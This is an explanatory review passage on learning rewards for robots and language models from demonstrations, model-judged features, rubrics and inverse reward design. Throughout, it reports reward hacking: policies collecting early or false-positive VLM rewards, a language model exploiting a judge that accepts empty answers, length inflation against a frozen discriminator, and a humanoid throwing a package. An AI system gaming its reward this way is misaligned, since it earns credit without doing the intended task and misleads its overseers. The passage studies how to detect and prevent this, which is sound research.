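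A reward feature scored by a model can fail because the model scores the rollout incorrectly, for example by counting a can as delivered while the gripper still holds it. It can also fail because the score is accurate but weighted too heavily in the reward. Demonstrations can help with both problems.

### Rewriting the instruction with a few demonstrations

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations to correct the VLM's judgement. They start from a common setup: a VLM, here Qwen3-VL, receives five frames of a robot's attempt and a sentence describing the task. It should output 1 if the robot has finished the task by the last frame and 0 otherwise. When they trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg using only these outputs as the reward, the reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often gave a reward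 before the nut was on the peg, and the policy learned to collect that early reward.

Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the sentence before training starts. It used three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, with each frame labelled as finished or unfinished. The search has four steps:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that all begin at its first frame and end one frame later each time. A demonstration of 100 frames gives 100 clips.
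2. Have the VLM judge the clips using the current instruction.
3. Give a second VLM the instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged examples, and ask for a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, and return to step 3, up to 100 times.

An instruction's score is

share of unfinished clips judged 0 + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged 1

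Because the factor is small, an instruction's score depends almost entirely on false positives, which are rewards for attempts that have not succeeded. An instruction that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00, higher than the 0.99 for one that recognises every success but wrongly accepts 2% of the unfinished clips. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers after finding an instruction that rejects everything, so they run it ten times, using two different models as the rewriter, and keep the best result.

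In one task, an arm has to move a can from a bin into the right container. The original instruction only described the scene and the goal. The rewritten one requires the can to sit fully and stably inside a compartment, and the gripper to have let go of it and stopped moving. These are the published error rates for four tasks:

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before | After | Finished clips recognised, before | After |
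|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Put a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

The second row shows why the training run failed. With the original instruction, an unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. In the stick task, by contrast, the VLM never gave a reward with the original instruction, but it recognised some of the successes with the new one.

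The zeros in the third column were measured on the same clips that the search used to choose the instruction. The unfinished clips all come from demonstrations that later succeeded, so none shows a robot dropping the can or wedging it against the rim. A policy in training often makes such mistakes, so the false positive rate on clips of its behavior could be well above zero.

Some of the rewritten instructions describe the demonstrations more than the task. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, which is probably the simulator's marker for the goal. Another describes a blue stick as red. An alternative instruction for closing a box with its lid is about whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, and it doesn't mention the lid. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that odd descriptions can work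 because they fit how the VLM perceives the scene, and policies trained with the alternative instructions did about equally well. But they acknowledge that an instruction fitted to so few videos could fail if the visual conditions change.

### Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

Suppose a policy early in training succeeds in one attempt out of 100. A detector that accepts every success and 26% of failures rewards about 27 attempts, of which 26 are failures. Training then reinforces whatever the robot did in those 26 attempts. A detector that recognises 69% of successes and accepts no failures usually rewards only the successful attempt, so learning is slow, but training doesn't reinforce failures.

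A VLM's mistakes are systematic, so a policy can learn to exploit its false positives. If the VLM always counts a can held just above the container as a success, a policy that stops there earns as much as one that finishes, and the reward gives no incentive to continue. A policy cannot exploit missed successes in this way, although they can push it towards the kinds of success that the detector does recognise. If the false positives were spread randomly over the failures, a policy could eventually learn to ignore them, because a success would still earn 1 and a failure only 0.26 on average.

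Several experiments support the view that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), randomly turning failures into successes slowed learning much more than randomly turning successes into failures, so even random false positives do damage. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that VLM reward models gave high rewards even when the experimenters had deliberately altered the trajectories or instructions so that they no longer matched. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with simulated false positives also did worse than agents that received an exploration bonus and no task reward.

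*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders in language-model training, adds that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it. In one experiment it covers, a policy learning to solve maths problems learned to exploit a judge that sometimes accepted empty answers. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

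Reward hacking remains a problem for robots even with stronger models. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward in *SOLE-R1* (2026), most failures were reward hacking, in which the robot received high scores but rarely completed the task. The models often missed brief events and gave moderate scores when objects were close together or aligned but the task was incomplete.

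Missed successes are still a problem. With the original stick instruction, even a perfect policy would have received no reward on the demonstration clips. Demo2Reward can probably tolerate so many missed successes because its training algorithms also learn from the demonstrations. The robot therefore succeeds often enough for some of its successes to be rewarded.

### Training robots on the new instructions

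Gumbsch and colleagues then trained policies with one VLM judgement at the end of each attempt. On four tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the originals. On the mug task, the policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Even policies trained on the true reward reached peak success rates of only about 60% to 80%, so the tasks were hard for the learning algorithm.

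In one test, a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, success averaged over three runs was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the old one, and about equal to success with a hand-written reward. The hand-written measure of success checked only whether the gripper had reached a target position, not whether the lid covered the pot.

Showing the VLM a demonstration directly, instead of rewriting the instruction, made the trained policies worse, as did asking it to explain its judgement or giving it the whole video. A VLM four times as large did no better. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that longer inputs make the judgement harder. If so, a short written checklist is a better way to convey what the demonstrations contain.

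Another option is to retrain the VLM. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, train one on videos from 24 sources, using elapsed time in each video as the label for progress. Retraining lowered the average error from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still chose the correct one of 11 progress levels only 13.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% before retraining and 9% for guessing. Elapsed time is a rough label because it keeps increasing when a demonstrator pauses. Even so, the progress scores improved policies in simulation and on all four real-robot tasks. Retraining doesn't always carry over to new settings, though. RoboReward, another retrained VLM, produced no useful policies in Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated MetaWorld tests, perhaps because its training videos showed real robots.

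Near misses remain the hardest cases, because two attempts can have almost the same robot motion and differ only in where the object ends up. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reserves the VLM for these cases by first rejecting attempts that look unlike an expert's, using a filter that needs less compute.

### Weighing a model's scores against expert answers

Demo2Reward changes what the model's score means. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal leave the scores alone and use demonstrations to determine how much each one should count. Their method, PARED, trains a language model to answer questions using a reward with eight features:

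- helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 1 to 10 by another language model, Gemma 3 27B
- five numbers for how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, which a statistical method finds from the words
- the answer's length in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes

People chose all eight features. The demonstrations, which are expert answers to the same kinds of question, set only the weights. PARED fits a discriminator, a classifier that, like the formula behind GRACE's scores, gives the probability D that an answer came from the expert:

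D = σ(w·P(φ) + b)

reward = log D

P(φ) consists of the eight features, their squares and the products of every pair, making 44 terms. The weights w and the constant b are fitted, and σ converts any number into a probability. An answer with D = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.1, and one with D = 0.1 gets −2.3. The squares let the reward peak at a moderate value of a feature, and the products let a feature's effect depend on the other features.

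As the policy changes, its answers stop resembling those the discriminator learned from. After a short warm-up, PARED therefore refits the weights before each policy update. The fit gives equal importance to the original data and to recent answers paired with matching expert answers. Once the policy's averages on all 44 terms equal the expert's, the discriminator can't distinguish the two, so the method extends the feature matching of ordinary IRL to squares and products of the features.

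### Fine-tuning, direct maximisation and PARED

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations. Each audience had its own discriminator. A third company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original model on 400 new questions per audience. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, leaving out ties:

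| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness directly | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's answers word by word. DPO trains it to prefer the expert's answer to a stored answer from the policy, without a separate reward function. Direct maximisation trains it to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores that PARED uses as features.

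PARED did best, but only after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it did no better than direct maximisation and worse than copying the expert answers. After fine-tuning, direct maximisation undid some of the earlier gain, lowering the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. This suggests that the highest-scoring answers are not necessarily good ones, and that the demonstrations contained useful information about how to combine the scores. But PARED also had the topic and length features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

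The result also reversed with another policy, Gemma 3 4B, where direct maximisation after fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons, PARED won 61.8% and fine-tuning alone won 50.1%. PARED therefore improved on fine-tuning for both models, but its learned weights beat a plain average of two scores for only one.

It's also unclear why PARED helped after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned policy already resembles the expert on the eight features, and further training with PARED made the overall match worse, increasing a standard measure of the distance between two sets of data from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judged quality of the answers still rose, so closer matching can't explain the improvement. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's bias toward certain styles might explain part of it.

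### How length became a loophole

To test whether refitting the discriminator matters, Wiliński and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned policy against one that was fitted once and then frozen. For both audiences, the frozen discriminator's weights on length and length squared were positive. The policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert answers averaged 532. Apart from its effect through products with other features, that increase raises the adult discriminator's odds that an answer is the expert's more than tenfold.

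By the end, the frozen discriminator rated a random expert answer as more expert-like than a random policy answer only about 8% of the time. A designer could use a rate this low as a warning sign, because calculating it requires only the demonstrations and no separate measure of quality.

With refitting, the policy's long answers made length a sign that an answer was not the expert's, and the average length stayed near 648 tokens. The refitted policy beat the original model in 85.8% of comparisons, while the frozen policy did so in 58.1%. The refitted policy beat the frozen one in 84.2% of direct comparisons.

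Removing length from the feature list worked almost as well. The other seven features gave a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. Refitting therefore made a large difference only when the list included a feature that the policy could easily inflate. As with GRACE's programs, a person could have spotted the risk before training by reading the weights.

### Criteria written from the gap between two answers

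PARED can't reward anything its eight features miss. For text, a language model can propose further features as grading criteria, such as "explains why this treatment suits the patient better than the alternatives". Another model marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes criteria for each question before training, using a reference answer as a guide.

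Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, have the model propose criteria by comparing the policy's answers with an expert's, and test each one on the same comparison. They need only eight questions with expert answers. For each question, the policy writes four answers, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes criteria that separate the expert's answer from those four. GPT-4o then marks all five answers on every criterion. A criterion's score is

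mark for the expert's answer − average mark for the policy's answers

If the expert's answer and one of the four policy answers meet a criterion, the criterion scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The score is lower if GPT-4o's marks vary across repeated gradings. The difference between the expert and the policy also drives the weight updates in IRL, but here it determines which features to keep.

The criteria go into a memory, sorted by topic, and the best in each topic go into the next prompt. After the first pass through the eight questions, Qwen3-32B is no longer given the expert answers when it writes criteria, although GPT-4o still uses them for scoring. This prepares Qwen3-32B for training, where most questions have no expert answer. It also makes the criteria more general. For summaries of government reports, an early criterion penalised too much detail about funding figures and scored 0.17. A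 later one penalised any figures or examples not in the original report and scored 0.50.

Once the scores stop improving, Xu and colleagues train the policy, Qwen3-8B, on the criteria. It learns to satisfy them, so the gap between its answers and the expert's shrinks. They then collect new answers from the trained policy and search for criteria again. Any difference that remains must come from something the earlier criteria missed.

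One example is a question about a 69-year-old man with a blocked artery in the brain, five hours after his symptoms began. Before the policy was retrained, the top criteria in memory included "Avoids markdown formatting and presents the answer in a single paragraph", and formatting criteria scored as high as 1.0, the maximum. The retrained policy wrote a plausible and more detailed answer, but unlike the expert's answer, it did not clearly explain why surgery to remove the clot was better than a clot-dissolving drug. The model then proposed a criterion about comparing the treatment with its alternatives, and this criterion scored 0.58.

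A judge with access to the expert answers compared the trained policies with the original model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement:

| Source of the criteria | Medical questions | Report summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | – |
| Language model given a few example comparisons | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| SibylSense, first set of answers only | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| SibylSense, with new answers from the trained policy | 60.6% | 52.9% |

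The gain on medical questions is substantial, and nearly half of it comes from the new answers. The gain on reports is small, and the extra 0.3 points from new answers could easily be due to chance.

The scoring rule can't distinguish spurious features from medically relevant ones. Avoiding markdown has nothing to do with medicine, but it perfectly separates the experts' answers from the policy's, and it scored higher than the criterion about treatment. Retraining helps because a policy can drop markdown quickly, after which the criterion no longer separates the answers. But the judge also used the expert's answer as the standard, so it may have rewarded some of the same superficial resemblance.

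### Comparisons without expert answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with criteria that people wrote and adds more during training. Before each update, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It then proposes criteria and weights for differences that the existing criteria don't cover. Suppose the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that meets this criterion but adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, so a new criterion is needed to distinguish them.

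They also prove that missing criteria can distort a training update by at most an amount proportional to their total weight. Adding a correct criterion therefore lowers this limit. The proof doesn't cover wrong additions. With no expert answer to compare against, the language model alone decides which differences are improvements.

On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the win rate rose from 46.4% with the human criteria to 55.0% with the added ones. The win rate reached only 48.1% when the model proposed criteria from one answer at a time, so comparing answers helped. But AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour long answers, and the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. On difficult science questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

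The question also limits how good the criteria can be. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a stronger model's answers with the policy's and fix the criteria before training. They note that a request like "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that any criteria for it will be vague. Rewriting such requests as specific scenarios before writing the criteria raised the score on a set of hard prompts from 71.0 to 76.5, with a small loss in following exact formatting instructions. Training with criteria for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6.

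Criteria that separate two answers well may differ from the ones an expert would choose. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares generated criteria with lists that experts wrote from the question alone. Two generators that learned from contrasts between answers recovered only 25% to 44% of the experts' criteria. A generator that wrote its criteria from the task matched the experts' lists more closely, but the match got worse after further training to tell better answers from worse ones.

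## Where proposed features fail to capture intent

A robot's reward can include a spurious feature or leave out something the person cares about. The right remedy depends on the cause, but every remedy tried so far requires some outside knowledge of what the person wants.

### Missing features

Suppose the true reward has two groups of features:

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) + v·ψ(τ)

The model proposed the features in φ and missed those in ψ. Let φ_E and ψ_E be the expert's average feature totals, and φ_π and ψ_π the trained policy's. The policy then falls short of the expert by

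loss = w·(φ_E − φ_π) + v·(ψ_E − ψ_π)

IRL shrinks the first difference, the one between φ_E and φ_π. Abbeel and Ng showed that if this distance is at most ε, the first part of the loss is at most ε times the length of the vector w. But IRL never measures ψ, so only the environment limits how large the second part can be.

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm can pass the laptop on either side, and a pile of signed papers lies under the right-hand path. The reward has features for goal distance and the laptop but none for the papers. The person's true weights are −1 on goal distance, −2 on the laptop and −2 on the papers.

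| Path | Goal distance | Laptop | Papers (missing) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.5 | 1.8 | 0 | −14.1 |
| Left detour | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | −11.5 |
| Right detour | 11.5 | 0 | 1.8 | −15.1 |

The person goes left nine times in ten and straight the other time. The two detours have the same totals on the proposed features, so they earn the same reward under any weights, and the fitted policy takes each of them 45% of the time. The person and the policy both average 11.4 on goal distance and 0.18 on the laptop, so the gradient is zero and the fit looks perfect. But 45% of the time the arm takes the other detour, over the papers, which the person never does and considers worse than going over the laptop. The average loss is 2 × 0.45 × 1.8 = 1.62 per trip, and more demonstrations in the same scene would not reduce it.

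Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this exposure with a number they call the teaching risk. They scale the true weights so that the whole vector has length one. When the learner has some of the features and lacks others, the risk is the length of the missing part. The weights −1, −2 and −2 form a vector of length 3, so leaving out the papers gives a risk of 2/3. In this case, their theorem limits the loss under the scaled weights to

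ε + teaching risk × D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. A perfect match on the proposed features removes only the first term.

A policy that matches the demonstrations on the learner's features can even do the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The expert moves right and alternates between the two best cells. A policy that moves left and alternates between the two worst cells has the same total for the middle-cell feature. A demonstrator who knew about the learner's limitation could alternate between the middle cell and the one to its right. The worst matching policy would then alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is less bad. But a person guiding a robot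 arm rarely knows which features the learner lacks.

Stronger optimisation can make a missing feature more harmful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers an agent that divides limited resources among things people value. Its reward always increases with the things it includes and omits the others. If the optimisation converges, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for speed would move closer to nearby papers whenever that saved time.

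Listing everything people value does not fully solve the problem either, because how the reward combines the features also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on that model and finds conditions under which an agent's objective can be catastrophic even if it includes all the attributes people care about.

ALGAE tries to address this by showing the language model where the robot and the person differ. In the papers example, this works only if the robot's best trajectory is the right-hand detour. The two detours tie, so the planner might return the left one, which matches the demonstration and ends the search. ALGAE's stopping test would do better, but only because it uses the ground-truth features. Bobu and colleagues let a person teach the missing feature by moving the arm away from the papers, but someone must first notice that the papers are at risk.

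### Features that move together

A list can also contain the right feature alongside another that always changes with it. Suppose the laptop always stands under a window in the demonstrations, so closeness to the laptop and closeness to the window have equal totals on every path. With weights a and b, their contribution to the reward is

a × laptop total + b × window total = (a + b) × laptop total

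The demonstrations can determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum is −2, the straight path earns −14.1 and the detour earns −11.5 no matter how the weight is split, so the arm always takes the detour.

Suppose the arm moves to another room, where the window is beside the detour instead. The straight path still passes over the laptop but is far from the window, and the detour has a window total of 1.8.

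| Weight on laptop | Weight on window | Straight path | Detour | Arm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −14.1 | −11.5 | Detour |
| −1 | −1 | −12.3 | −13.3 | Over the laptop |
| 0 | −2 | −10.5 | −15.1 | Over the laptop |

The arm protects the laptop only if the laptop feature has at least 64% of the weight. Fitting is likely to split the weight evenly, because the two features have identical gradients. ELEMENTAL, for instance, starts all its weights at the same value, so its updates would keep these two equal.

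Training a policy can also break the correlation between two features, even if the scene stays the same. Good answers may be longer than bad ones in the demonstrations, but a policy can make its answers longer without making them better, as happened with PARED's frozen discriminator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that mostly covers language models, calls this feature-level exploitation and argues that it is common because superficial traits are easier to produce than real improvements.

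The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations in rooms where the laptop and the window are apart. Masked IRL needs less varied demonstrations because a language model uses the instruction to mark the window as irrelevant. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the irrelevant parts of the state on the real arm, the rewards learned with masks changed less than those learned without them. But Masked IRL relies on the language model to identify which of the two features matters, and the demonstrations can't correct a wrong choice because they fit both explanations.

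### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot could also keep track of what its reward leaves uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the scenes the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. None of the training maps contains lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava on a new map.

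Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols, the probability of writing the weights w̃ when the true weights are w is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that optimises w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

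P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of the weights w before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over the behaviour that each possible written reward would produce. Training contains no lava, so the lava total is zero under every written reward. The lava weight therefore does not affect exp(β w·φ̃) or Z(w), and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

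But uncertainty alone would not make the robot avoid the lava. Suppose a designer who never considered laptops writes a reward with a weight of −1 on goal distance, and the robot considers laptop weights of −2, 0 and +2 equally likely. The straight path over the laptop is worth −14.1, −10.5 or −6.9, while the detour is worth −11.5 in every case. The straight path has the better average, −10.5, so a robot that maximises expected reward still takes it. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning.

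The method can also handle features that always occurred together in training. In one test, some cells register as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other, though the two sensors had agreed in training. The written reward relies on one sensor, and the literal robot goes to those cells. The cautious robot goes to a target that registers on both sensors.

But caution helps only if a safe option exists. In the room with the window beside the detour, the worst case is −14.1 for the straight path and −15.1 for the detour, so a cautious arm would take the straight path over the laptop. Caution can also cause a needless detour when the unfamiliar object is harmless, such as a napkin.

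Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a version where the designer had built no lava feature and the robot had to reason from raw observations. The robot still avoided the lava. The calculation takes a lot of compute because Z(w) requires finding the best behaviour under many possible rewards. As an approximation, the researchers treat the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as demonstrations and run inverse reinforcement learning on them.

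Inverse reward design works less well for rewards written by a language model. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the method's assumption that the designer chooses, from a set of options, a reward whose behaviour is approximately best under the true reward. No one has made that choice if a model writes the reward and the resulting behaviour goes unexamined. Eureka does choose among rewards by the behaviour they produce, but it judges that behaviour by task return, so its choice is evidence only about the success measure.

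### Users with unusual preferences

Language models propose what people usually want, so they are most likely to miss unusual preferences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour. Their experiments give little evidence of how often the two disagree, because most people would want to keep coffee away from a laptop or an agent out of lava.

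In the window example, suppose the cup holds iced coffee and the person wants to keep it out of the sun. The cup has a tight lid, so they aren't worried about the laptop. The true weights are then 0 on the laptop and −2 on the window, but a language model that has to choose between the two features would probably pick the laptop. That prior helps most users, but here it would lead the arm to take the sunny detour in the new room, worth −15.1 to this person, instead of the straight path, worth −10.5.

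If the usual wishes are to keep the cup upright, near the table, and away from the laptop, the person and the person's face, only 31 of the 242 preferences in the Masked IRL experiments contain nothing unusual. The rest include at least one unusual wish, such as holding the cup close to the laptop. But the instructions named the quantities that mattered, and the demonstrations showed which direction the person wanted. The experiments therefore tested unusual weights on familiar features, which IRL can learn, but not whether a language model can guess a feature that few people care about.

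The obvious remedy is to ask the user. Merker and colleagues built a robot that asks about the features that vary most between demonstrations. How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who pay attention to each feature and others who ignore it. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation it observes, and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account.

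The robot also changes how it fits the weights. For a neglected feature, it relies mostly on the new demonstrations. For the other features, it relies mostly on the original ones, because someone concentrating on the laptop may pay less attention to keeping the cup level. In simulation, people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. The robot generally learned a better reward when it chose its questions this way than when it asked about random features.

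The gain of 0.021 in Merker and colleagues' user study depended on this weighting. Without it, the reward learned from the same demonstrations got worse by 0.017. When they applied the weighting to all three ways of asking, the differences between the three were no longer statistically significant. That comparison favors the other two ways, because a robot that hasn't named a feature can't determine which one the person was concentrating on.

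Naming the feature in an explanation changed how people taught. Participants mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified the problem. But the explanation didn't make teaching noticeably easier. The average workload rating was 25.6 with an explanation, 28.3 after watching the robot and 28.1 with no guidance, and the differences were not significant. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

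The study doesn't show that questions can uncover unusual preferences. The researchers told participants the four goals in advance and reminded them before each condition. The robot can also ask only about features on its list, which a language model shortens first in cluttered scenes. In simulation, GPT-5.2 removed features it predicted a typical person would not need, and the simulated people cared about none of the four irrelevant objects: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The robot would never ask about the apple, even if someone had a reason to keep the cup away from it. Merker and colleagues suggest having the robot ask whether a feature matters before it requests demonstrations. That would take little of the person's time, so the robot could ask about unlikely features too.

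### Right words, wrong code

Even when a model names the right feature, its code may compute something else. In ALGAE's arm task, the last six of the 97 numbers in the state are the person's position followed by the laptop's. A function called "distance to laptop" that reads the first three of these six computes the distance to the person instead.

IRL can compensate for some coding errors. If a feature has the wrong sign, its weight can change sign too, and if the code uses centimetres instead of metres throughout, the weight can shrink by a factor of 100. Other errors are harder to detect. If the code measures the distance from the laptop to the robot's fixed base instead of to its hand, the feature has the same value on every trajectory in the scene. The demonstrations and the policy then always match on that feature, so its weight never changes, and a test that checks only for mismatches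 would miss the error.

A unit error can also change the shape of a feature. The laptop feature is 0.3 metres minus the distance, or zero beyond 0.3 metres. If the model writes 30 instead of 0.3 while the simulator uses metres, the feature is 29.7 at a distance of 0.3 metres and 29 at one metre. It never reaches zero on an ordinary table, so the arm always earns more by moving farther away. Plain distance has the same problem even in the right units. Whatever its weight, a weighted sum rewards moving from 1.0 to 1.3 metres as much as moving from 0 to 0.3, so a reward for staying 30 centimetres away and otherwise ignoring the laptop needs the threshold inside the feature.

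Capturing some intentions also requires multiplying features rather than adding them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package with both hands but learned to lean its torso against it. In the paper's system, RDA, a vision-language model watches the rollouts and revises the reward code. RDA multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact measurements, so pushing earned nothing unless both hands were on the package. If RDA had added a term for hand contact instead, the robot could still have earned some reward by pushing with its torso.

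*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) examines faulty reward code in grid worlds, most of it written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Some programs used the wrong numbers for the agent's actions or read information that the environment didn't provide. Others gave small rewards too often. In a task where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, one program added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

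Human experts make similar mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write rewards for the grid with food and water described earlier, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was in itself, while a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

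A hypothetical reward for that grid gives 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. This ranks the situations sensibly, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.8 per step without ever eating. An agent that goes to eat earns 1 per step for a while, then nothing on the walk back after it gets thirsty, so it averages less than 0.8.

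A complete description of the environment prevents many coding errors. When Wang, Tang and colleagues listed every action and variable in the prompt, all the reward programs passed their checks for invalid actions and undocumented variables. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the programs measured the right thing.

They also trained a policy briefly on each reward and reported the problems to the model. On the key-and-door task, success was 58.3% with the first program and 97.6% after up to three revisions. It was only 68.6% when the model received the training numbers without any explanation of common failures. With a fixed list of common failures but no diagnosis of the specific program, success was 87.6%, and the difference from full feedback could be due to chance. In a stricter test, the model also received the full description and the list of failures when writing the first program.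 Revision then showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks. Much of the gain may therefore come from better instructions at the start.

The diagnoses can also be wrong. One rule flagged reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. On a task with a locked room, removing this rule raised the success rate from 71% to 100% in a test with three seeds. The flags had apparently led the model to change rewards that were working. The rule also needs a success measure, which a user may not have.

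### Tests that share the blind spot

Reward designers relied on trial and error long before language models automated it. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward that way. Trial and error can produce a reward suited only to one training setup. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward in the setup where the designer tested it but does worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

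One study compared more than 5,000 reward functions in a grid world with food and water, using different learning rates, algorithms and discount factors. It scored each reward function by how much time the agent spent not hungry. Some worked well in one setup and badly in another, and their rankings were largely uncorrelated between setups. Of the 30 practitioners in the study, 68% overfitted their rewards.

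A search like Eureka's tests many more rewards than a person could, usually with one algorithm and one configuration, so it probably faces the same risk of overfitting to them. Retraining with another algorithm would help detect this. But if the retrained policies are scored with the same success measure, the test can't detect anything the measure omits.

Lee and colleagues show that a success measure can miss whether behaviour is faithful to the instructions. They gave Eureka and RDA the same language model, instructions and computing budget on four humanoid tasks. Eureka succeeded slightly more often, but GPT-4.1 rated its behaviour as less faithful to the instructions, at 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.70 for RDA. In the package task, Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the target instead of pushing it. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the ratings were closer, at 0.87 for Eureka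 and 0.95 for RDA, so the success measure missed less.

RDA's search on the package task shows that a policy can succeed long before it behaves as intended. An early policy moved the package to the target every time, but its rating for following instructions was only 0.30. The success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search. RDA kept revising the reward, and the rating rose to 0.68.

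GPT-5 judged the videos during RDA's search, and GPT-4.1, from the same company, gave these final ratings. RDA therefore optimised for something close to the final test, while Eureka did not. If both models miss a fault, such as jerky motion, the search can keep it and the ratings will not reveal it. The thrown package is obvious to anyone who watches the video, but the size of the improvement is less certain. People who had not worked on the rewards would be better final judges, like the students who judged Eureka's running humanoid.

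Demonstrations can also have the same omissions as the reward used to generate them. ELEMENTAL's simulated demonstrations came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose someone tests a method this way on the coffee task, with a ground-truth reward that covers only goal distance. The demonstrator then goes straight over the laptop. If a language model proposes a laptop feature, IRL will not learn to penalise being close to the laptop, and may even reward it. The final policy will match the demonstrations and score well on the ground-truth reward, so the model's useful suggestion will look like a mistake in the results.

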